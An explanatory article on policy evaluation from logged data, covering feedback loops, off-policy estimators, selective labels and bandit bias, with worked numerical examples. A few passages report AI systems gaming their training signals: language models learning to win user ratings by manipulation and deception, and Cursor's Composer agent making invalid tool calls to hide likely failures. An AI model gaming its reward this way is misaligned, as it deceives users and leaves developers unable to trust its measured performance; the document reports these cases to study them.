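# Evaluating Learned Policies on Their Own Data: Selection, Feedback and Performative Effects

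## What does it mean to evaluate a policy on its own data?

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Examples include a bank's rule for granting loans, a doctor's practice of giving one drug to younger patients and another to older ones, and a program that picks which article a news site shows each reader. Many policies are now learned, meaning that a computer fits the rule to records of past decisions and their results. Some policies choose partly at random, for example by showing one article with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. Policy evaluation means estimating how good the results are when decisions follow a given policy. The records produced while the policy was in use are often the easiest data to obtain for this, and sometimes the only data.

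Each entry in such a record consists of a situation, an action and an outcome. In a medical example from *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024), the situation is the patient's age and medical history, the action is the treatment, and the outcome is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. A collection of these entries is called logged data. The logging policy is the one in use when the data were collected, and the target policy is the one being evaluated. A policy's value, written V(π) = E[R] in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), is its average outcome over the situations that come up, the actions the policy picks in them, and any remaining chance in the result. R stands for reward, the usual name for a numerical outcome that the decision-maker wants to be high. Data are on-policy when they come from the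 target policy and off-policy when they come from another policy. Evaluating a policy on its own data is therefore on-policy evaluation, which is the easy case under the right conditions.

Evaluating a policy on its own data is difficult because the data usually come from a loop: the policy acts, someone records the outcomes, an analyst or a program uses them to evaluate the policy, and the same outcomes are then used to retrain it. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) diagrams this loop as a control system and finds that a decision can feed back into almost any stage, from who turns up next to the data used for retraining. In one of its examples, a voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers. Some of them stop using it, so later recordings come mostly from native speakers. Average accuracy on those recordings could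 well rise even though the assistant hasn't improved for anyone.

### Three questions behind one average

The obvious thing to do with a log is to average the outcomes, and people ask that one number to answer three different questions.

How well a policy has done so far is a question about the people it has already served. If the record is complete, we can answer it by averaging the recorded outcomes, without any statistical theory.

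*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) examines how the advertising system behind the Bing search engine would have performed over the same period had someone intervened to use a different policy. The paper illustrates how such comparisons can mislead with an old medical comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, open surgery and removal through a small puncture.

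| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Puncture | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

The puncture has the better overall average, yet surgery did better on both small and large stones, because doctors had mostly sent the easy cases to the puncture. To estimate how each treatment would have done if everyone had received it, one can apply its success rate for each stone size to all the patients with stones of that size (357 of the 700 had small stones). This gives about 83% for surgery and about 78% for the puncture, the reverse of the raw averages. The estimate holds only if stone size was the only factor that affected both the doctors' choice of treatment and the patients' recovery. Bottou and colleagues say bluntly that the real problem is the confounders nobody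 knows about.

Using the average from the log to predict how the policy will do from now on requires assuming that the future will resemble the period of the log. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that this assumption can fail even when the target policy produced every entry. The world may change for outside reasons, which they call passive change, or because of the policy's own actions, which they call active change. For example, a robot's motors corrode with age and also wear according to how hard the robot has driven them. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) makes the same point about averaging estimates from successive past periods, which gives a sensible figure for the past but may give a poor one for the next period.

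People deciding whether to keep a policy generally want to know how it will perform in the future or how it compares with an alternative, but the easiest thing to measure from its log is how it performed in the past.

### A case in which the average works

Suppose a clinic reminds patients under sixty of their appointments by text message and all other patients by telephone. It applies this rule to 1,000 patients, and 600 of them turn up, so the estimated value of the policy is 0.60. For a success rate, the standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth) is the square root of 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000, or about 0.0155. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, so the clinic can report 0.60 plus or minus 0.03. If it repeated this many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value.

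The clinic gets this strong result with very little work, since it needs no model of its patients and no theory of why reminders help. But it does need its data to be a fixed number of independent draws from a fixed distribution. This is the classical setting that *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) starts from, and in it the sample mean is unbiased, meaning right on average. For a policy in use, that setting amounts to five assumptions.

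1. The clinic fixed the policy beforehand. Nobody picked the rule, or adjusted it, after seeing how these 1,000 patients behaved.
2. The sample size did not depend on the results. The clinic settled on 1,000 in advance and did not stop counting after a good week.
3. The clinic recorded every outcome.
4. The environment stayed the same. The patients, and the effect a reminder has on them, did not change during the exercise, and for a forecast they must not change afterwards either.
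5. The policy did not influence the measurement. The receptionist marks a patient as present or absent in the same way whichever reminder went out.

Recording every outcome matters because missing records can bias the average. Suppose 600 out of 1,000 patients turned up, but the clinic lost the records of 200 of the 400 who did not. The average over the remaining records would be 600 out of 800, or 0.75, instead of 0.6. Losing records at random would not have caused this bias. In *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove the general version for decisions made in sequence. Value estimates stay unbiased when the gaps are ignorable, which roughly means that they carry no further information about the outcomes, but can be biased when the gaps are informative. Real feedback is often far less complete than a clinic's records. In *Reinforcement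 Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a study of Meta's AI chatbot, only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received the "love" reaction that the researchers used for training.

More data do not correct for a false assumption. With 100,000 patients, the clinic's margin of error would shrink to plus or minus 0.003, but that margin covers only random sampling error. If the estimate is biased, a larger sample makes the clinic more confident in the wrong number.

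### Five ways in which the assumptions fail

Lending is a simple example of missing outcomes for untaken actions. A lender that rejects an applicant never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the public files for 2012 from LendingClub, an American online lender. Of the 390,644 applications in the study, the company rejected 337,277, about 86%. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644 ended in default, a rate of 16%. That rate describes only the issued loans, so the lender cannot tell from it alone what a more generous policy would have cost.

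Sampling can also depend on earlier results. An online platform that recommends videos gives more exposure to videos that have done well so far, so the amount of data on each one depends on how its earlier viewers happened to react. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, use such a platform to explain why the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors may not mean what it did for the clinic. Data collection is called endogenous sampling when the policy or earlier outcomes determine what enters the record.

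Suppose a shop tries twenty subject lines for its newsletter, keeps the one opened most often, and announces its opening rate as the rate to expect from now on. The shop has evaluated its policy on the same data it used to choose it. The top option usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because it was lucky, so its measured rate tends to be too high. This upward bias is called the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) describes how it arises in learned policies, where optimisation favours decisions that look better in the estimates than they are.

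A policy can change the environment in which it operates. For example, a navigation app sends thousands of drivers leaving a concert down the quickest road, which fills up and is no longer the quickest. This example comes from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of research on models whose deployment shifts the data they later receive. Such a shift is a performative effect, and in the traffic example it can happen without any driver gaming the app. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces.

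Finally, the policy may influence the scorer. A chatbot that flatters its users can collect more thumbs-up ratings than one that gives better but less welcome answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found, in experiments with simulated users, that language models trained on such ratings reliably learned to win them by manipulation and deception. Developers often replace the human rater with a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments, and the policy may learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

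These failures can occur together. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study a lender that observes repayment only from the applicants it accepts, and whose published model changes the population that applies. The errors can also be in opposite directions. Shin and colleagues show that sampling which favours the apparent winners biases averages downward, whereas choosing the apparent winner afterwards biases its reported average upward.

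### Reinforcement learning and the need for fresh data

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a reward, and shifts its policy towards actions that brought higher rewards. In many well-known cases, the learning stopped before the policy went into use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. They argue that systems that still receive rewards after deployment should keep learning from them. Some already do. The code editor company Cursor retrains its autocomplete model, Tab, on users' reactions, and Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

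Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the scheme with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%.

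A loop of this kind can produce all five failures. When Tab shows nothing, Cursor does not learn whether the user would have accepted the suggestion it held back. This also affects the headline results. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, which gives about 1% more accepted suggestions for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28). The higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from leaving suggestions out, though this may still be a real gain because it spares users unwanted interruptions. Each update also changes which suggestions users see next, so earlier results affect what data are collected. Because each new version is chosen using the latest data, its score on those data is not an independent test.

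A deployed policy can change its environment. For example, the ride-hailing company Lyft has used reinforcement learning to match drivers with passengers, according to Behdin and colleagues. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches available later. Most research on reinforcement learning ignores these effects of the deployed policy, according to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

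Cursor's coding agent, Composer, is an unusually clear case of a policy influencing how it is scored. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company at first discarded training examples in which the agent had made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid calls as negative examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written.

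Given all this, one might expect developers to prefer data from some other source. For training they have good reason not to. Tab learns by a policy gradient method, which estimates how a small change to the policy's parameters θ would alter its average reward. In its simplest form the calculation is

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s)],

where J is the average reward, s the situation, a the action, and π_θ(a | s) the probability that the policy takes that action in that situation. The average on the right runs over actions drawn from the current policy. After an update the stored actions belong to the previous version, and averaging over them no longer gives the right direction of change. Importance weights, which compare how likely the two policies were to take each action, can correct for part of the mismatch. Cursor instead collects new data, in a cycle that takes one and a half to two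 hours for Tab and about five for Composer.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a second advantage of fresh data, which is that they come from situations the model gets itself into, including those that follow from its own mistakes. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested how much this matters for shortening a language model's reasoning. Training on outputs continually resampled from the current model shortened them quickly without reducing accuracy. An off-policy variant trained on fixed datasets shortened them only modestly and lost a good deal of accuracy.

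So on-policy data can be right for improving a policy and still give a poor estimate of its value. Data can be on-policy even if some outcomes are missing or the scorer isn't independent. Cursor requires each new version of Composer to pass a separate set of tests before release, rather than relying on the training reward alone. The company measured the improvement to Composer 1.5 by running versions side by side on live users. The improved version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

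## What can logged data show about a policy that did not produce it?

Cursor could compare versions of its agent by running them on live users. In other settings, nobody wants to run a new policy without some evidence that it is good, and Taufiq points out that a randomised trial of a new treatment may be expensive or unethical. But a hospital or a website usually has a log from the policy it already uses. Off-policy evaluation uses such a log to estimate the value of a different policy, called the target policy. This is difficult because the target policy would choose actions at different rates from the policy that produced the log.

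### Reweighting the log

Suppose a logging policy picks action A 80% of the time and action B 20%, at random. A succeeds in 50% of cases and B in 70%. The target policy picks A 20% of the time and B 80%. In a log of 1,000 records, we would expect 800 uses of A with 400 successes, and 200 uses of B with 140 successes. The plain average is 540 out of 1,000, or 0.54, which is the value of the logging policy.

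To estimate the value of the target policy, we can count each record more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the target policy would have taken that action. A record of A gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a record of B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimate is then

(400 × 0.25 + 140 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.66,

which matches the true value, 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7.

This method is inverse propensity weighting, a form of importance sampling. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. Writing μ for the logging policy and π for the target policy, the estimate from n records is

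V_IPW = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i | s_i) / μ(a_i | s_i).

To see why it works, take one situation s and let r(s, a) be the average outcome of action a in it. Action a turns up in the log with probability μ(a | s), and each time it does, its outcome counts π(a | s)/μ(a | s) times. So the average weighted outcome is

Σ_a μ(a | s) × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × r(s, a) = Σ_a π(a | s) r(s, a).

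The logging probabilities cancel, so the right-hand side is the average reward the target policy would get in that situation. Averaging over situations gives V(π) without requiring a theory of why either action succeeds.

The cancellation depends on three conditions. First, the logging policy must have had a positive chance of taking every action that the target policy might take (the overlap condition). Second, the propensities must be correct. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call it "perfect logging" when a system records them as it acts. A website can do this, but a hospital generally has to estimate how likely its doctors were to choose each treatment. Third, as in the kidney-stone comparison, the recorded situation must include everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

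Even when all of this holds, the estimate is less precise than its 1,000 records suggest, because the 200 records of B carry 80% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i².

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16), or about 308. *PipelineRL* (2025), a paper on training language models, describes this measure as the number of samples from the current policy that would do as well as the weighted ones.

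### Predicting the missing outcomes

The direct method starts by fitting a model r̂(s, a) that predicts the outcome of any action in any situation. It then averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

V_DM = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_a π(a | s_i) r̂(s_i, a).

A direct estimate, which uses a reward model fitted to the log, needs no propensities and has no large weights. It is correct if the model is accurate for the actions the target policy favours, but the model learns mostly from the actions the logging policy favoured. Dudík and colleagues note that it may therefore be accurate mainly where accuracy hardly matters. The problem grows with the number of actions. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, discusses recommendation systems with catalogues of up to millions of items, many of which rarely or never appear in the log for a given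 kind of user. For those items, a reward model has to extrapolate, which can bias it strongly, while small propensities make the weighted estimate very noisy. The direct estimate is even less trustworthy if someone chose the target policy because the same model rated it highly.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

V_DR = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a | s_i) r̂(s_i, a) + w_i (r_i − r̂(s_i, a_i)) ].

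Suppose a poor model in the example predicts a 60% success rate for both actions, so the direct estimate is 0.60. The model is 0.1 too high on A and 0.1 too low on B, so the correction is 0.8 × 0.25 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.06, which brings the estimate to 0.66. If instead the model is right but the log wrongly records both propensities as 0.5, weighting alone gives 0.38. The doubly robust estimate is still 0.66, because the errors of a correct model average to zero however we weight them.

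| | Correct propensities | Propensities wrongly logged as 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reward model | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Model predicting 60% for both actions | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The estimator therefore needs either the model or the propensities to be right. In practice both are usually a little wrong, which is the case Dudík and colleagues set out to analyse. If μ̂ is the estimated propensity, a line of algebra gives the bias in situation s as

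Σ_a π(a | s) × [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)] × [1 − μ(a | s)/μ̂(a | s)].

The two errors multiply, so if both are small the bias is very small. (The formula assumes the model came from separate data, such as one half of a split log.) Double robustness does not help with unrecorded reasons for the choice of action, which can make both parts wrong at once. It also does not remove the large weights, and Taufiq notes that the estimator still has high variance when the two policies differ a lot.

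### Why long sequences defeat plain weighting

Many policies make a series of decisions, each of which affects the next situation. A doctor may adjust a dose every week, for example. One complete run is an episode. Its probability depends on the policy's choices and on how the environment responded to them, but the environment's part is the same under both policies and cancels. The weight of an episode with T steps is therefore the product of its single-step weights:

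w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T, where ρ_t = π(a_t | s_t) / μ(a_t | s_t).

Trajectory-wise importance sampling multiplies each episode's total reward by this weight and averages over the episodes. It is unbiased, like the single-step version, but its variance can be very large.

Suppose the choice between A and B comes up ten times in each episode. At one step, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25. Over ten independent steps, it is 3.25 to the tenth power, or about 131,000. The effective sample size is roughly the number of episodes divided by that figure, or about eight for a million episodes.

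Under the target policy, the most common mixture is eight Bs and two As, which makes up 30% of episodes. Under the logging policy, that mixture occurs about 7 times in 100,000, and each occurrence gets a weight of 4,096. A log of 1,000 episodes most likely contains none, and the estimate is then far too low. If the log does contain one, the estimate may be several times too high. Unbiasedness means only that these errors average out over many repeated logs, but an analyst has just one.

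One improvement uses the order of events. A reward at step three cannot depend on an action at step seven, so it only needs the weights up to step three. *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) introduced this method, called per-decision importance sampling, and proved that it is also unbiased. In the example, it reduces the average squared weight on the first reward to 3.25, but the average for the tenth reward is still 131,000.

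Per-decision weighting can even increase the variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives a small, contrived two-step problem in which trajectory-wise weighting has a variance of 0.12 and per-decision weighting 0.24. Errors at different steps can offset each other when all the rewards share one weight, and separate weights may undo this. For long horizons, the paper proves that the trajectory-wise variance grows exponentially with the number of steps under mild assumptions, whereas in some problems the per-decision variance grows at most quadratically.

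### Remedies and the bias they add

Clipping limits the weights to a maximum value. With a maximum of 2 in the single-step example, each record of B has a weight of 2 instead of 4, and the estimate falls to 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 × 0.7 = 0.38. When outcomes cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, and more data will not correct this. Clipping makes most sense when few records exceed the maximum. Taufiq describes a variant that uses the reward model's prediction wherever the weight is too large, which replaces the clipping bias with whatever bias the model has.

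Self-normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of records:

V_SN = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i.

Suppose the log happens to hold 220 records of B instead of 200, with the success rates unchanged. The plain estimate rises to 0.71 because each extra record counts four times. The self-normalised estimate stays at 0.66 because the extra records also raise its denominator. In small samples, the self-normalised estimate is biased towards the logging policy's own value, though the bias vanishes as the log grows. With a single record, for example, the weight cancels and leaves the raw outcome, which averages 0.54.

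| Method, 1,000 records | Average estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.66 | ±0.084 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 0.66 | ±0.052 |
| Weights clipped at 2 | 0.38 | ±0.041 |
| New data from the target policy | 0.66 | ±0.029 |

Of the three estimates that use the old log, the clipped one has the smallest margin of error and is the only one that is badly wrong.

Precup and colleagues compared several estimators on 100 randomly generated decision problems. In one of their two conditions, the logging policy chose between two actions with the target's 80:20 shares reversed, so the single-step weights were again 4 and 0.25. Self-normalised trajectory weighting did much better than the plain version. Tree backup, the best method over the medium and long run, does not use the logging probabilities. It uses its current value estimates for the actions not taken. Self-normalising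 is still unreliable when episodes are very long, because one episode's weight tends to be far larger than the rest and the estimate then depends almost entirely on that episode's outcome.

A third remedy avoids multiplying along the sequence. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, weight each step by how often the two policies visit its situation, and then by the single-step ratio for the action:

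w(s, a) = [d_π(s) / d_μ(s)] × [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)],

where d_π(s) is the share of time that the target policy spends in situation s. They illustrate it with places arranged in a circle. The logging policy usually moves clockwise and the target policy usually moves anticlockwise, with the same probability. The trajectory weights explode, yet over time both policies visit every place equally often. The first ratio is therefore 1, and the weight does not depend on how long the sequence is.

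Nobody has observed the target policy running, so an analyst has to estimate the visiting ratio from the log. Liu and colleagues do this by searching for weights that balance the flow into and out of each situation. If the family of functions they search does not include the true ratio, the error passes into the estimate. The method also assumes that the recorded situation contains everything about the past that affects the future, which trajectory weighting does not require. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) states the method's overlap condition as a positive sampling probability for every combination of situation and action that the target policy can reach, and warns that the weights can still be large where the target policy often goes but the log has little data.

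### Language models

Importance weighting is difficult to apply to long responses from a language model, even though the model computes an explicit probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the importance weight is a product too, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that its variance grows exponentially with the length of the response. This can happen even when the model being evaluated is nearly identical to the one that produced the data. If the average squared weight per token is just 1.01 and the tokens behave independently, the average squared weight of a 1,000-token response is about 21,000.

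The same problem arises in training, where the responses often come from a slightly older copy of the model, and developers disagree about how to handle it. *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) describes the standard practice as weighting each token separately, which is an approximation that avoids the long product. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this a misapplication of importance sampling, because the reward is for the whole response, and says it causes some training runs to collapse. Its alternative uses the geometric mean of the token ratios. VESPO criticizes this method for ignoring length. If every token has a ratio of 1.01, the true weight is about 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and 21,000 for one of 1,000, but the geometric mean is 1.01 for both. All of these methods accept some bias in exchange for stability,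 which may be acceptable for a small training step but is harder to accept when estimating how good a model is.

Language models are easier to evaluate than medical treatments in one important way: running a new model is often cheap and safe, and the main expense is getting people to grade its answers. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) considers a developer who has human grades for an old model's responses but none for the new model's. Another language model can grade all the responses, and the human grades can then correct its mistakes, as in the doubly robust estimator. When the old and new models differ substantially, however, nearly all the importance weights are close to zero, so the correction practically disappears and the automatic grader's errors remain. *OTROPE* instead converts each response to a list of numbers representing its meaning, then weights the graded responses so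 that, as a group, they resemble the new model's responses in meaning. In the paper's experiments, this method had lower error than the alternatives. It does not need token probabilities, but it relies on the automatic grader making similar mistakes on responses with similar meanings.

Weighting performed poorly in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which compared five language-model policies on 4,961 prompts from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena. The raw weights gave effective sample sizes below 1% of the log. Stabilising the weights raised this above 80%, but the weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of policy pairs correctly, about the rate expected by chance. Generating new responses and scoring them with an automatic judge, calibrated on a small set of trusted grades, ranked 94% of pairs correctly. The trusted grades came from GPT-5 rather than from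 people, so the 94% measures agreement with GPT-5's grades.

A high effective sample size shows only that no small group of records dominates the estimate. Setting every weight in the A and B example to 1 raises the effective sample size to its maximum of 1,000, but it also returns the estimate to 0.54, the value of the wrong policy. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to coverage. Only 19 to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region that contains 90% of the target policy's responses. Their formula for the smallest possible standard error includes the factor 0.9/√β, where β is that logged share. At 19% this factor is only about 2, so most of the 24- to 61-fold penalty they report seems to come from the formula's other factor, which measures how differently the two policies distribute their responses within the region.

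They also found that the token probabilities were less reliable than one would hope. They computed these by feeding each finished response back through the model and reading off the probability of each token. One of the five policies was a clone of the logging policy, so all its weights should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but they measured 26%.

Language-model agents, which take actions such as searching a shopping site and clicking on an item, add more steps to the product of probability ratios. Some of their actions are also costly or irreversible, so running the new policy is no longer an easy alternative. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) returns to a form of the direct method. It trains a model of the environment on logged episodes and lets the new agent act inside it, one step at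 a time. In the paper's tests, this method ranked agents more accurately than the classic estimators, but errors in the simulated environment can still build up from step to step.

### Outcomes that nobody could have recorded

In all these cases the log contained at least a few relevant records, but sometimes it contains none. The clinic described earlier always reminds patients under sixty by text message and everyone else by telephone, with no random choice. Suppose half of its 1,000 patients are under sixty, and 280 of the younger patients and 320 of the older ones turn up. We want to know how many would turn up if the clinic telephoned everybody, but its log has no records of patients under sixty being telephoned.

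Inverse propensity weighting estimates the new policy's value at 0.32. It gives the younger patients' records a weight of zero because the new policy would never text them, which is equivalent to assuming that none of them would turn up. Self-normalising gives 0.64, which is equivalent to assuming that they would turn up at the same rate as the older patients. The log can't support either assumption because it doesn't show how younger patients respond to a telephone call. Anywhere from none to all of the 500 might turn up after one, so the new policy's value is somewhere between 0.32 and 0.82. Collecting more records under the old policy would not narrow that range. The average weight of 0.5 is a warning sign, because it should be about 1 with full overlap.

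The selective labels problem arises when past decisions determine whose outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a defendant stays in jail before trial, nobody can observe what they would have done if released, so testing a prediction model on the available outcomes measures its error only among the people released. The same problem applies to people who are refused loans. In the LendingClub data used by *Hidden Tails*, 180,903 applications had credit scores below the company's minimum of 660 and none led to a loan, so any estimate of these applicants' default rate is an extrapolation from other people.

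Evaluating models only on issued loans can change which one looks best. *Hidden Tails* compares three loan-default models by each one's average loss on the worst 5% of its predictions. The model with the lowest loss on issued loans came last when the analysis covered all applicants, on the assumption that refused applicants default at the same rate as similar accepted ones. The other two models kept their order.

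That assumption is doubtful because a lender may have refused applicants for reasons it did not record. *Hidden Tails* relaxes it by choosing a number Γ and assuming only that the odds of default among hidden cases are within a factor of Γ of the odds among similar observed cases. If half of the observed borrowers default and Γ is 2, the default rate among similar hidden cases can be anything from one third to two thirds. This gives a range of possible losses for each model. In simulations, raising the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cut the average width of the reported interval from 0.61 to 0.15, but more data could not have cut it below 0.095, the part due to the hidden outcomes. An analyst also cannot determine the right value of Γ from the data, and so has to defend the choice on other grounds.

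The paper checks the method by hiding more than half of the known repayment outcomes and comparing models without them. Assuming no difference between hidden and observed cases gave a verdict in all 120 comparisons, but 16 were wrong. With the true Γ of 3, the method settled 37 of the 60 comparisons at the 5% level, all correctly, and left 23 undecided. I don't think this is a reason to expect clear answers in lending, because the test used the true Γ.

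Comparing decision-makers can show more. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly assign cases to two groups of human decision-makers, one of which has an AI's advice. Suppose loan officers working alone approve 50 of every 100 applicants, of whom 5 default, while officers with the advice approve 60, of whom 8 default. The number of applicants per 100 who would repay if they all got loans, G, is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The officers working alone refuse G − 45 good applicants and the advised officers refuse G − 52, a difference of 7 whatever the value of G. The advice therefore gives 7 more good applicants a loan but leads to 3 more defaults. The lender can decide whether that is worth it without knowing either group's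 total number of mistakes.

The argument assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on getting the loan and not on who approved it. It also works only for decision-makers whose decisions took effect. Suppose the AI decided alone and, out of every 100 applicants, approved 10 whom the officers had refused. All 10 might repay, or all 10 might default. If refusing someone who would repay counts as much as approving someone who defaults, the difference between the AI's and the officers' mistakes is known only to within a range of 20 per 100 applicants. An AI that approved only applicants the officers had also approved would leave no such uncertainty, because the log would contain the outcome of every loan it would make. D'Amour adds that combining the records of both groups gives tighter bounds than comparing the AI with either group alone.

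Differences between individual officers can help in a similar way, because a lenient officer's records include some applicants whom a strict one would have refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives conditions under which these differences determine a prediction model's error exactly. It finds those conditions too strong for most purposes and derives bounds on the error for when they fail. The log still has no outcomes for applicants whom every officer refuses, unless the lender approves a few of them at random.

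## How does data collection that responds to results bias the averages?

Off-policy evaluation is simplest when the logging policy stays fixed during data collection, but many systems adjust their policy as results come in, which is a form of endogenous sampling. For example, a website testing five headlines may start by showing all of them, then show the ones that get more clicks to more visitors.

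Programs that work this way are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to find out which machine pays best while spending money to play them. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest average so far. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus to each option's average, with larger bonuses for options it has tried less, and picks the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

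These algorithms are designed to collect a high reward during the experiment. Afterwards, people usually want to know how good each headline was, and the obvious estimate is its average reward in the log. That average is generally biased, even if the log is complete and nothing about the visitors has changed.

### Unlucky starts

Suppose someone flips a fair coin once, and flips it again only if the first flip was a success. Half the time the first flip fails and the average is 0. A quarter of the time the first flip succeeds and the second fails, so the average is 0.5. In the remaining quarter both flips succeed and the average is 1. The expected average is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the coin's true success rate is 0.5.

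Nothing is wrong with the individual flips. If 1,000 people ran this experiment and pooled their flips, they would expect 750 successes in 1,500 flips, which is exactly half. The bias arises because a second flip tends to pull a lucky start back towards 0.5, while an unlucky start never gets a second flip. Shin and colleagues give a general formula for the bias of an option's average:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / E[number of tries].

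In the coin example the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of flips is 1.5, so the bias is −0.125.

Now suppose we make the second flip with probability 0.9 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. The expected plain average is then 0.40, which is still too low, but inverse propensity weighting can now correct it. We divide the result of the second flip by the probability of making it, or count it as zero if it did not happen, then add the result of the first flip and divide by two. The expected estimate is exactly 0.5. The same calculation still gives 0.375 in the original version, because a second flip after a failure had no chance of happening.

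### When the bias is downward and when it is upward

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this downward bias is a general feature of algorithms that meet two conditions. Under the first, called Exploit, an algorithm that would pick an option with a poor average would also pick that option if its average were better, all else being equal. Under the second, when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. Greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling algorithms can all meet both conditions. When both hold, the expected average of every option at any time fixed in advance is at or below its true value. It equals the true value only if the option's own results do not affect how often the algorithm tries it.

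The theorem also applies to the best option, which may even have the largest bias. Suppose option A succeeds 90% of the time and option B 80%. A greedy algorithm tries each once, then gives a third try to whichever did better, or to A if they tie. By Nie and colleagues' formula for this case, A's expected average is 0.864 and B's is 0.792. A's average is more biased because A usually loses the third try if its first fails, whereas B rarely gets that try even if its first succeeds. A's expected lead in the logged averages is therefore about 7 percentage points instead of 10.

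Shin and colleagues call the title of that paper misleading for practitioners, because the theorem applies only when the option and the stopping time are both fixed in advance. They separate three ways results can bias an average. Sampling is optimistic if better results for an option lead to more tries of it, which biases its average downward. Stopping is optimistic if better results end the experiment sooner, which biases the average upward. The third is the winner's curse, which also biases the reported average upward.

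Optional stopping can bias an average substantially. If someone flips a fair coin until the first success, the expected average is about 0.69 instead of 0.5, because a run that starts with a success ends before any failures can lower the average. In a comparison of two web pages, stopping as soon as page A is far enough ahead exaggerates the difference by making A's average too high and B's too low.

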